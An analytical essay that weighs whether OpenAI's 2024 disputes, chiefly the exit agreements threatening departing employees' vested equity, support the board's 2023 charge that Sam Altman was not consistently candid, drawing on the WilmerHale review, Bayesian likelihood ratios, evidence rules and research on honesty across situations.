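# Did OpenAI's 2024 controversies bear out the board's charge that Sam Altman was not candid?

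## What did OpenAI's board accuse Sam Altman of in November 2023?

Sam Altman has been chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023. The board dismissed him that month for not being "consistently candid" with it, then took him back under pressure from staff and investors. The directors gave the public no examples at the time. In May 2024, three disputes about OpenAI's conduct became public almost at once. They concerned exit papers that threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity, a ChatGPT voice that the actress Scarlett Johansson said resembled hers, and computing power that the company had promised to safety researchers but not delivered. Critics of Altman took the disputes as proof of the board's accusation. Whether they are proof depends first on what the accusation was, and it is narrower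 in some ways than people remember and broader in others.

### The dismissal and the return

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization and could hire and fire the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the mission, not to shareholders, and the independent directors held no equity.

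OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair), and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo (head of the question-and-answer site Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur), and Helen Toner (of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority that removed Altman.

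The board told Altman of his dismissal on a video call on Friday 17 November, with a few minutes' notice, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who was removed as chair but was to keep his job, resigned within hours. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a laboratory of their own, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board, which he would not join at first. The agreement also included an independent review of the old board's allegations, as Lessin recounted in *So Where’s That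 New OpenAI Board?*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary.

### The wording of the charge

The board made its accusation in one sentence of the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published on the day it dismissed Altman. After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The board added that it no longer had confidence in his leadership. It did not mention any incident, date or subject.

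Being candid requires more than being truthful. A chief executive who answers every question accurately but never volunteers an awkward fact is truthful but not candid. This matters to a board because outside directors learn much of what they know about a company from the person they are supposed to supervise, and they cannot ask about a matter they have never heard of. The charge against Altman could therefore be true because he withheld information, even if he told no lies.

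The word "consistently" is harder to pin down. "Not consistently candid" is weaker than "consistently not candid": the directors wrote only that they could not count on Altman's openness, not that he misled them as a rule. The natural reading is that they saw a pattern, since boards do not normally say such a thing publicly over a single lapse, though one lapse would make the phrase literally true. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people for a New Yorker investigation of Altman, also described a pattern in an April 2026 interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They had found no decisive incident, only an accumulation of smaller ones. With a charge like this, Altman can explain away any one incident without answering the rest, while his accusers may pile up many weak incidents that come from the same few unhappy colleagues and are worth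 less as evidence than their number suggests.

The words "with the board" mean that the charge doesn't cover what Altman told employees, customers, reporters or the public, whatever those statements may suggest about him. The closing words, about hindering the board, also exclude trivial omissions, since an omission counts only if it kept the board from doing its work.

One of the private memos that Sutskever compiled for his fellow directors opens with a list of what he considered Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour. The first item is "Lying", according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation. The board's public accusation was milder and requires less evidence to establish.

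### Lies, omissions, broken promises and ignorance

People who say Altman "lied" often conflate four kinds of conduct that require different proof. Suppose a company requires a safety review before launching a product, and the review never takes place.

| Kind of conduct | What the chief executive does | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Tells the board that the product passed, knowing that it did not | That the statement was false and that he knew so when he made it |
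| Misleading omission | Briefs the board on the product at length and leaves the missing review out | That he knew of the gap and that the board needed to know |
| Broken promise | Assures the board that the review will come before the launch, and it does not | That he gave the assurance and the company did not keep it |
| Careless ignorance | Tells the board that the product passed because a deputy told him so, and never checks | That the statement was false and that he could easily have found out |

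The charge covers lies to the board and omissions that misled it. A broken promise alone is not enough, since plans can fail for honest reasons. The promise was a lie if the speaker never meant to keep it. If he later learned that the company would not keep it, letting the directors go on believing that it would was a misleading omission. Judging a broken promise therefore requires evidence of what he intended when he made it and what he said once it looked unlikely to be kept.

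A chief executive cannot withhold a fact he does not know, though his ignorance is a failure of diligence and may be a good reason to replace him. He still comes close to dishonesty if he vouches for something he has not checked, or if he avoids checking because he suspects what he would find. Both bear on his candour, but both are hard to prove from outside because the evidence would look much the same if he had simply been busy and inattentive.

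The example in the table is close to a real allegation. In *OpenAI #16*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of McCauley leaving a board meeting and hearing from an employee about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there before the required safety review was finished. Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefing. If he knew, he left out something the board had every reason to care about. If he did not know, the case belongs in the table's last row.

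The other examples the directors eventually gave also mix alleged omissions with possible lies. Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). That alleged omission is easier to excuse than ChatGPT's later fame suggests, because OpenAI staff had treated the launch as a low-key research preview. The directors also complained that Altman had not disclosed his interests. The House Oversight Committee (2026), relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote to him that the directors had known little about his personal investments and could not tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. This omission is more clearly important, because a board cannot police a conflict of interest that it does not know exists. The directors also objected to Altman's accounts of what other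 directors had said. Those accounts would be lies if he knew they were false, but they could also have come from a misunderstanding.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised review. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives. They examined the management and governance complaints people had brought to the prior board, and other issues they came across themselves.

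The lawyers found that the prior board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The special committee endorsed his rehiring, and the board declared its full confidence in him and gave him back his seat.

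Much of the press treated WilmerHale's finding as an acquittal. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the inquiry had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal, which is accurate but does not mean it cleared him of all wrongdoing. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, interpreted the finding to mean that the board should not have fired him, which goes further than the published words. WilmerHale found that the board was free to dismiss Altman but was not obliged to. Most boards can dismiss a chief executive over poor results or a clash of temperament, but very little short of grave misconduct compels them to. The finding is therefore consistent with Altman having kept facts from the directors, and also with the directors having misjudged him.

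The lawyers' finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal is some evidence that he did not lie to the board, since proven lies would arguably have been serious enough to require it. It is little evidence against a string of omissions. Its weight also depends on what the lawyers meant by "mandate", which OpenAI did not explain. According to thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman who was paraphrasing the New Yorker, the inquiry considered only narrow claims of possible criminality. If that is right, the bar for removal was so high that the finding is almost no evidence of candour.

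The lawyers' conclusion closest to the charge itself was that the November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors believed what they had written and were not using candour as a cover for a quarrel about safety or money. They could still have been mistaken about Altman, and OpenAI published no finding on whether he had in fact been candid. The conclusion is also slightly at odds with the one about haste. The board had described a "deliberative review process", while the lawyers found that there had been no full inquiry. Both descriptions can be true only if the directors deliberated at length among themselves and investigated little.

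OpenAI's summary also lists causes that the lawyers had ruled out: concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list does not include statements to the board, which were the whole subject of the charge. It also does not rule out a complaint that Altman had kept directors uninformed about a safety review, because that complaint would be about what he told them, not about the product.

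Two of the directors who dismissed Altman later acted in ways that count somewhat in his favor. Sutskever expressed regret within days, and D'Angelo stayed on the board, which Taylor said was unanimous in supporting Altman. Neither action amounts to a retraction, because a director can believe that a chief executive was less than open and still conclude, after almost the entire staff threatens to leave, that the company is better off with him.

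A full report might have cleared some of this up, but O'Brien and Hadero noted in the Associated Press in March 2024 that OpenAI had not released one. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relaying Reuters, still described the report as unpublished. Two months later, the New Yorker reported that the inquiry had never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary is compatible with that, since it mentions briefings to the special committee and a set of findings but no document containing them.

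Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge, whom thezvi quotes from the article, called this "an absolute, outright lie". Even if the briefings never took place, the evidence given doesn't show that Altman lied, because he was reporting a belief and may have been wrong. Either way, nobody outside a small circle knows which allegations WilmerHale tested or what it concluded about each. A federal judge also kept WilmerHale's findings from the jury in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

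### The question in April 2024

In March 2024, Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over", complained of leaks by "people with an agenda", and apologised for not handling a dispute with one former director with more grace and care. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes would make sense if the old directors' complaints had merit, but companies also make such changes after any public governance crisis.

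Altman's accusers later spoke of "deception", a stronger word than any in the November announcement, but they added no detail. In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, and declined to give specifics (Fortune, 2023). When the review ended, she and McCauley issued a joint statement in which they recalled telling the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in O'Brien and Hadero).

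The details available to the public came from unnamed sources. Newspapers reported at the end of 2023 that Sutskever had brought other directors about twenty examples of Altman misleading people. The people allegedly misled were OpenAI executives, so even if every example was accurate, they would bear only indirectly on the charge. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned its founding mission, not what Altman had told his directors. Neither Toner nor McCauley had yet publicly described a specific incident under her own name.

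## When does later conduct support an earlier accusation?

Without named incidents, anyone judging the charge against Altman in the spring of 2024 had to rely on indirect evidence. The disputes that became public that May seemed to provide some, though they did not concern what he had told his directors. How far they support the charge depends on what one is trying to show.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

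People who say that later events "proved the board right" may mean any of these:

- Altman misled the prior board (the directors in office when he lost his job) about particular matters.
- Altman tends to mislead people.
- The board was right to dismiss him.

An email in which Altman told the directors something he knew to be false would come close to proving that he misled them on that matter. It would be weaker evidence that he tends to mislead people, since plenty of people lie once under pressure without making a habit of it. A lie to a business partner in 2024 would be some evidence of that tendency, but it would bear on whether he misled the earlier board only through the tendency, because the lie was not told to the board.

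Whether the board was right to dismiss Altman depends on much more than his honesty. OpenAI's announcement put the directors' loss of confidence in its own sentence, and a board can reasonably lose confidence in a truthful chief executive who is careless or has poor judgment. Even if he misled the directors, they might have been wrong to remove him as they did, with no settled successor and a staff ready to walk out.

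Saying the board was "right" could also mean either that it reasoned well from the evidence it had in 2023 or that its conclusion was correct. Either can be true without the other. Events in 2024 could make the board's conclusion look better or worse, but they could not improve its reasoning.

### What makes evidence count

Later conduct makes the board's charge against Altman more probable only if that conduct was more likely if the charge is true than if it is false. Critics of Altman often observe that an episode "fits" the charge, but this is not enough to corroborate it, because most things a chief executive does are compatible with his having misled his board.

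The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

To update a belief, one multiplies the odds one started with by this ratio. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a chief executive is accused of misleading his board, and an observer thinks the charge is as likely to be true as false (odds of 1 to 1). A former business partner then produces a letter in which the executive lied to her about a contract. Suppose such a letter would come to light 30% of the time if the charge were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the observer should now think the charge 75% likely. If the letter had been equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the observer should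 stay at 50%, however shocking the letter was.

The ratio can also fall below 1. If the partner's files instead showed the man volunteering bad news he could have hidden, and this was three times as likely if the charge were false, the observer's estimate should drop to 25%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first thought the charge 10% likely, or 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9 after reading the incriminating letter, which is also 25%. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly an episode supports the charge and still disagree about whether Altman was candid.

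Most mistakes come from neglecting the ratio's denominator, the probability of a later scandal if the charge is false. A company that grows as fast as OpenAI did will fall out with some of its employees and suppliers even under an honest chief executive. After the board publicly questioned Altman's candour in November 2023, reporters were also looking for examples, and people with grievances had an audience for them. Both the growth and the attention make a scandal about honesty more probable even if the charge is false, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

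Describing an episode more specifically can raise the likelihood ratio. OpenAI's bitter dispute with former staff was nearly as likely under an honest chief executive as under a dishonest one. But an honest chief executive would be much less likely than a dishonest one to deny knowing of a document he had discussed the week before. The value of each 2024 episode as evidence therefore depends mostly on its details, and often on just one or two of them.

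### How American courts treat the same inference

American courts have long been wary of arguments that infer one piece of bad conduct from another. The federal courts' *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* forbids a party to use a wrong or other act to prove someone's character and then argue that he acted accordingly on the occasion in dispute. A prosecutor cannot prove that a man robbed a shop in March by showing that he robbed a different one in January and is therefore inclined to rob shops. Judges have traditionally defended the ban on the grounds that jurors give character too much weight or may punish a defendant for the January robbery, not on the grounds that character is irrelevant. Goode (2024) notes that the ban also comes up frequently in civil rights and employment discrimination cases.

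The same rule allows evidence of other acts for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, a plan, knowledge or "absence of mistake". Suppose a manager says he never noticed a harsh clause in his company's standard contract. Evidence that he struck the clause from a friend's contract a year earlier could be admissible because it tends to show that he knew about it, whatever sort of person he is. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a jury that hears about an act for one purpose may use it for another. Federal appeals courts disagree about when to admit such evidence, and *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, proposes amending the rule to resolve the conflict.

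Rule 404, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), makes an exception for witnesses and allows evidence of their character under separate rules. The main one on honesty, *Rule 608. A Witness's Character for Truthfulness or Untruthfulness*, lets a party attack a witness's credibility through testimony about his reputation for truthfulness or another person's opinion of it. A lawyer may also ask about past lies in cross-examination. Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a study aid for law students, explains that if the witness denies them, the lawyer generally cannot bring in outside evidence to prove them. This limit keeps the trial from being sidetracked by disputes over old lies. These rules applied in Musk's federal suit, Musk v. Altman.

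Rule 404 doesn't bind newspaper readers, but its distinction is still useful. A 2024 dispute can bear on the charge as evidence of character, by suggesting that Altman tends to mislead people. It can also bear on the charge directly, if it brings out a document that shows what he knew, or what he told directors, while the prior board was in office. Such a document is usually stronger evidence and requires no theory about his character.

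### Do people who deceive in one setting deceive in others?

Later conduct can support an earlier accusation by revealing a person's character, but only to the extent that honesty in one setting predicts honesty in another. Philosophers distinguish two forms of regularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) calls stability and consistency. Stability means behaving the same way whenever a similar situation recurs, while consistency means doing so across different situations. Altman's critics need consistency, because exit papers and a board briefing are different situations. Consistency can't be taken for granted, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers. Her friends could rely on her, even though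 we would not call her honest.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did the classic research, publishing the first volume of their results in 1928. They gave tests of deceit to 10,865 American schoolchildren. Fairchild (2006) describes their methods. In one test, the researchers collected pupils' answers to a vocabulary test, secretly copied them, and returned the originals with a key for the pupils to mark their own work. They then identified cheats by checking for answers that had improved. In another, they gave each child a numbered box containing puzzles and a dime, and later checked which boxes came back without the dime. They also asked children whether they had cheated, to see who would lie about it. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit was a unified trait, and that both depended on the situation.

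The correlations behind that conclusion were low but not zero. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, puts the average correlation between any two tests of honesty, altruism or self-control at about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half the children cheated on each of two tests with that correlation, 60% of those who cheated on the first would also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who had not. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability only to 60%.

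Croom, who defends the idea of character, objects that the result of any single test depends a good deal on chance. He reports that when the researchers combined several tests into one score, the correlations rose to between 0.50 and 0.60. The figures he gives are for helpfulness, so the improvement for honesty is less certain. He also points out that children behave less consistently than adults. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, many psychologists had by the 1980s given up the extreme view that situations explain nearly everything, and very few hold it today.

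Experiments on adults have mostly found modest links too:

- Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, paid 63 students according to their self-reported performance in spotting differences between pictures, throwing, and a test of strength. How much each student exaggerated was relatively stable across the tasks. But all three took place in one laboratory, for an average payment of less than five euros, so the study is better evidence of stability than of consistency.
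- *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* describes an experiment in which 65 people could follow a rule at a cost to themselves, and about a week later reported die rolls that nobody else could see. Those who had followed the rule more closely reported lower rolls, with a correlation of −0.29.
- *What Deters Crime?* compared cheating on a die task in five countries with how likely people said they were to commit seven illegal acts. The correlation was 0.08 overall. It was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, where students accounted for the result, and not significant in China, Colombia or Portugal.

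All of these involve small stakes and no career to protect. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, looked at real misconduct. In 2015 hackers released the customer records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. The researchers matched paying customers, by name and billing address, to people in jobs where records of misconduct exist. They then compared people with a bad record to similar people with a clean one. Below, defendants in civil fraud suits brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, are compared with financial advisers of similar age in the same county.

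| Group | People with a record or accusation of misconduct | Paying customers among them | Paying customers in the comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% | 2.2 |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 2.4 |
| SEC defendants | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a paid account was among people with a bad record than among people without one. The SEC figure is the least certain because chance could more easily have produced it.

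The researchers also studied American public companies between 2008 and 2014, and found 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs who had paid to use the site. In a given year, 5.6% of the companies in the sample faced a shareholder class action or had to correct their accounts. The risk roughly doubled, rising by 5.6 percentage points, where the chief executive or finance chief was a customer. Use of the site by other top executives made no difference, which counts against the explanation that some companies have a culture of cheating. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out other explanations, such as badly behaved companies choosing badly behaved leaders.

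### From averages to one person

Given these findings, a proven deception is serious but not decisive evidence about a person's conduct in other settings. Companies led by Ashley Madison customers had double the risk, but that was still only about 11% in a given year, so roughly nine times in ten nothing came to light. A clean record is even weaker evidence in a person's defence. About 97% of the police officers with records of misconduct had no paid account, so not having one was hardly a sign of good conduct.

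Altman's case differs from all of these studies in ways that could strengthen or weaken the inference from his later conduct. Lying to employees about company business is much closer to lying to a board than adultery is, and that closeness probably matters. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend again, a stronger link than the one with infidelity. But that research started from recorded misconduct, whereas the disputes of 2024 began as accusations, so applying it to Altman requires first establishing that he deceived anybody. None of these studies measured how often chief executives who mislead their staff also mislead their directors.

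Evidence that Altman tends to mislead people is also weaker evidence that he misled the prior board in particular. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an episode raises the probability that he has this tendency from 50% to 75%. Suppose too that the probability that he misled the board is 80% if he has the tendency and 40% if he doesn't. The episode then raises the overall probability that he misled the board from 60% to 70%, an increase of 10 points compared with 25 for the tendency itself.

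### Four questions to put to each episode

Whether an episode from 2024 is strong or weak evidence depends mainly on the answers to four questions:

1. Was a statement false or misleading?
2. Did Altman himself make it, or answer for it?
3. Did he know that it was false or misleading?
4. Was it made to people who were entitled to the truth from him, as a board is?

A company's harsh treatment of people is deceptive only if somebody said something untrue or hid something that mattered. It is easy to forget to check for either when the conduct is ugly, but a company can be entirely open about treating people harshly. Such treatment may still be a good reason to think less of its chief executive.

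Large companies speak through lawyers, press officers and standard forms, so Altman's own part needs separate proof. A chief executive should bear the blame if a document he signed is wrong, but his signature doesn't prove that he read it. Only his own words and choices are good evidence of his honesty. His honesty also depends on what he knew and when, since a statement that was true in July may have become false by December.

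The audience matters because people owe more openness to some listeners than to others. Directors are entitled to hear unwelcome facts without asking for them. Employees about to sign away legal rights are entitled to the truth about what they are signing, though not to a full account of the company's plans. Someone negotiating a fee with OpenAI can expect not to be lied to, but can hardly expect to be told the most it would pay. A deception therefore bears more on the board's charge when the relationship is closer to the one between a chief executive and a board.

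Each clear "yes" removes an innocent explanation and so raises the likelihood ratio. A clear "no" on whether anyone was misled, or on whether Altman knew, brings the ratio close to 1, so the episode barely changes how likely the charge is to be true. A "no" does not clear him, because the directors' complaints rested on other events.

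## Did Altman know that departing staff were threatened with losing their equity?

Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for Vox, that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman replied the next day, 18 May 2024. He acknowledged that the company's papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published company papers that contained such a provision and his signature. The papers are some evidence against his denial, but they do not prove that he lied, although many people thought they did. He may have signed them without reading them, or he may have known that the company could cancel equity without knowing that its staff used this as a threat.

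### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, or PPUs, which carry a right to a share of its profits. Many employees earned more in PPUs than in salary. The units vested over a set period, after which employees thought of them as their own, like wages already paid. Because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, holders could turn their units into money only at a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI organised. The company was worth about $80 billion, and one person's units might be worth millions of dollars.

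*OpenAI Exodus* (2024), a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a condition from the papers people signed when they joined OpenAI. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the partnership that issued their equity units and against its other partners, or the company would cancel the units. A separate clause dealt with unvested units, so this one applied to equity that people had already earned.

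In a general release, a person normally gives up the right to sue over past events, and someone who read the clause closely would probably have expected to sign nothing more than that. The agreement OpenAI gave departing staff was much longer and included an arbitration clause, a non-solicitation clause, a ban on interfering with the company's business relationships, and a lifelong promise not to disparage it. It also included a promise to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. People who signed could therefore neither criticise OpenAI nor explain their silence, and those still working there had little chance of learning what they would be asked to sign.

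The promise covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" that were "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A derogatory statement can be true, so the clause went further than defamation law. Anyone who broke it was liable, without limit, for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. The LessWrong post also interpreted the ban on interference as forbidding almost anything that might lower the company's value. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the agreement, thought it only barred departing staff from stealing business relationships, and the post later added a note that he might be right.

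Departing employees often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them and was told that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, writes that the company always extended the deadline when somebody challenged it. Even so, a week is little time to find a lawyer and decide about what may be most of one's savings.

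One departing employee found a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and wrote instead that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". This threat was subtler and perhaps more useful to the company, because an owner who can't sell his units may get nothing from them for years, while the company can truthfully say it hasn't taken them away.

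When the man's challenge led OpenAI to explain where it got this authority, it pointed to the papers of the holding company that handles its equity. They gave it the power to:

- cancel the vested units of a leaver who did not sign a general release within 60 days;
- reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company";
- decide which holders could take part in a tender offer.

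### Those who refused and those who signed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI by 18 April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which he believed meant giving up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of no one who had refused before him. Since the agreement forbade signers to mention it, the practice was unlikely to become public until someone refused to sign.

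Not everybody else signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have done so, but it also names several who declined or never received the agreement. The non-disparagement clause was also older than the threat to equity. Someone who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to give, had an exit agreement that included such a clause but did not mention units. The threat could only have been added after the company began granting equity, which fits the 2019 date OpenAI later gave.

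Hilton signed, but he is willing to criticize the company, and is a named source for the New Yorker's account of the unreviewed ChatGPT release in India. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, he called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to issue such agreements so widely, so aggressively and in secret. But he did not think it would ever have dared to enforce one, because doing so would have looked terrible. He thought the agreements mainly affected how constrained people felt, and that some signers might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause.

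Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at the AI evaluation group METR, described something similar in the same discussion. She had signed the agreement and knew about the clause, but was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. Piper also found that none of the staff she spoke to had thought much about the line about a release when they joined. These accounts make it a little more plausible that Altman didn't know, because if clever people with a lot of their own money at stake overlooked the power to cancel units, a chief executive with hundreds of papers to sign could have overlooked it too.

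### From the first report to the release

Vox asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its report on Friday 17 May. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokeswoman answered only that the "statement reflects reality". Several former employees told Piper it would be a very big change.

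Altman posted late on Saturday afternoon that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, whether or not people signed. He said the provision should never have been "in any documents or communication", took the blame, and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. He wrote that a team had already been fixing the standard papers "over the past month or so" and that any former employee who was worried could contact him. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) summarised this as a claim not to have known that the exit deals contained non-disparagement clauses. That is broader than his actual denial, which was about cancelling equity. He mentioned non-disparagement agreements as though he already knew about them.

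The statement that nobody had lost equity appears to be true. Kokotajlo is the most likely exception, but a 60-day period starting in mid-April would have run into June, so OpenAI may not have had occasion to cancel his units before it promised not to. The statement offers little reassurance, though, because if nearly everyone complied, OpenAI would have had little reason to cancel anyone's equity, whether or not it meant the threat.

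On Wednesday 22 May Vox published the documents. OpenAI had already told the site that it was contacting former employees, and that evening it sent a fuller statement. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release people from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It also said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. Four days earlier, Altman had posted that former employees who were worried could contact him, but this meant that someone afraid of OpenAI would have had to ask its chief executive for a favour.

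The company then sent former staff a memo, which CNBC saw and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes, acknowledging that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units. It said OpenAI would not cancel any vested units. In some letters, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement, which leaves it free to change its mind. Other letters released people only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. The former employee from 2017 noticed that revealing the agreement's existence was still forbidden, and asked for permission before doing so.

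When the LessWrong post was published, only five people had publicly reported their release, and the post suggested that OpenAI might have passed over some of the most important critics. Piper replied in the comments that she was in touch with many former employees and was "quite confident" that the retraction was wide. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a letter, apart from those with mutual agreements, such as Sutskever. People who had left earlier sometimes had to ask. OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which leaves open whether they could sell regardless of what they had signed.

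### What the signatures prove

| Paper | What it did | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Gave OpenAI the powers to cancel vested units and to shut holders out of tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Termination letter | Told leavers to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep their vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
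| Exit agreement | Bound leavers to confidentiality and non-disparagement, in return for equity they already had | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

The evidence against Altman's deputies is stronger than the evidence against him. Kwon and Yoon signed a letter to departing employees that stated the condition in plain language. Lightcap signed the agreement that people were under pressure to accept. Altman signed a long legal document that created the power to take away equity, listed among many other powers. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked papers suggested he had known. They do suggest it, but the case depends on whether he read what he signed and what exactly he was denying.

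Altman could have meant two things by "this". He had just been writing about the provision, so he may have meant that he did not know it existed. But "happening" describes a practice more naturally than a clause, so he may have meant that he did not know people were receiving threats. If he had read and remembered the 2023 papers, his denial was false if he meant the provision, but could still be true if he meant the threats.

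The second interpretation rests on a real distinction. A careful reader of the holding company's papers would have learned that departing staff had to sign a general release or lose their units, but not that OpenAI's version of the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism, or that its staff were giving people seven days to decide. To know those things, Altman would have had to see the exit agreement, or hear about it from Lightcap, Kwon, Yoon or somebody who had left. No document or witness has publicly shown that he did.

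Altman may also have signed the holding company's papers without reading them. Piper, who reported the story, found three signatures on the signature page, all of them Altman's. These are weaker evidence that he read the papers than they look, because one person often signs several times when acting for several related companies, and may do so in one sitting while a lawyer turns the pages. But the signatures do rule out the excuse that the papers containing the provision never reached him.

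Lawyers are more likely to clear an unusual clause with the chief executive than a routine one, so it also matters how unusual this clause was. Non-disclosure agreements are common in the technology industry. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) cites a 2018 survey by the workplace network TeamBlind in which more than 15% of workers said an NDA had silenced them. Threats to vested equity are much rarer. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", and Piper found only one other major company, TikTok, that did something similar. Mowshowitz asked around and concluded that lawyers do not add such terms unless the client wants them.

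But the client may not have been Altman. OpenAI had a legal team and other senior executives, and Kwon took responsibility for the clause lasting so long. Mowshowitz also reports a conversation with someone who drafts employment agreements and who at first defended OpenAI's papers as mostly standard. This person thought anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, but considered the seven-day deadline highly unusual and did not accept that a "release of claims" could include a secret lifelong ban. If some specialists consider it normal to require non-disparagement in exchange for equity, one of them could have written that requirement without asking anyone.

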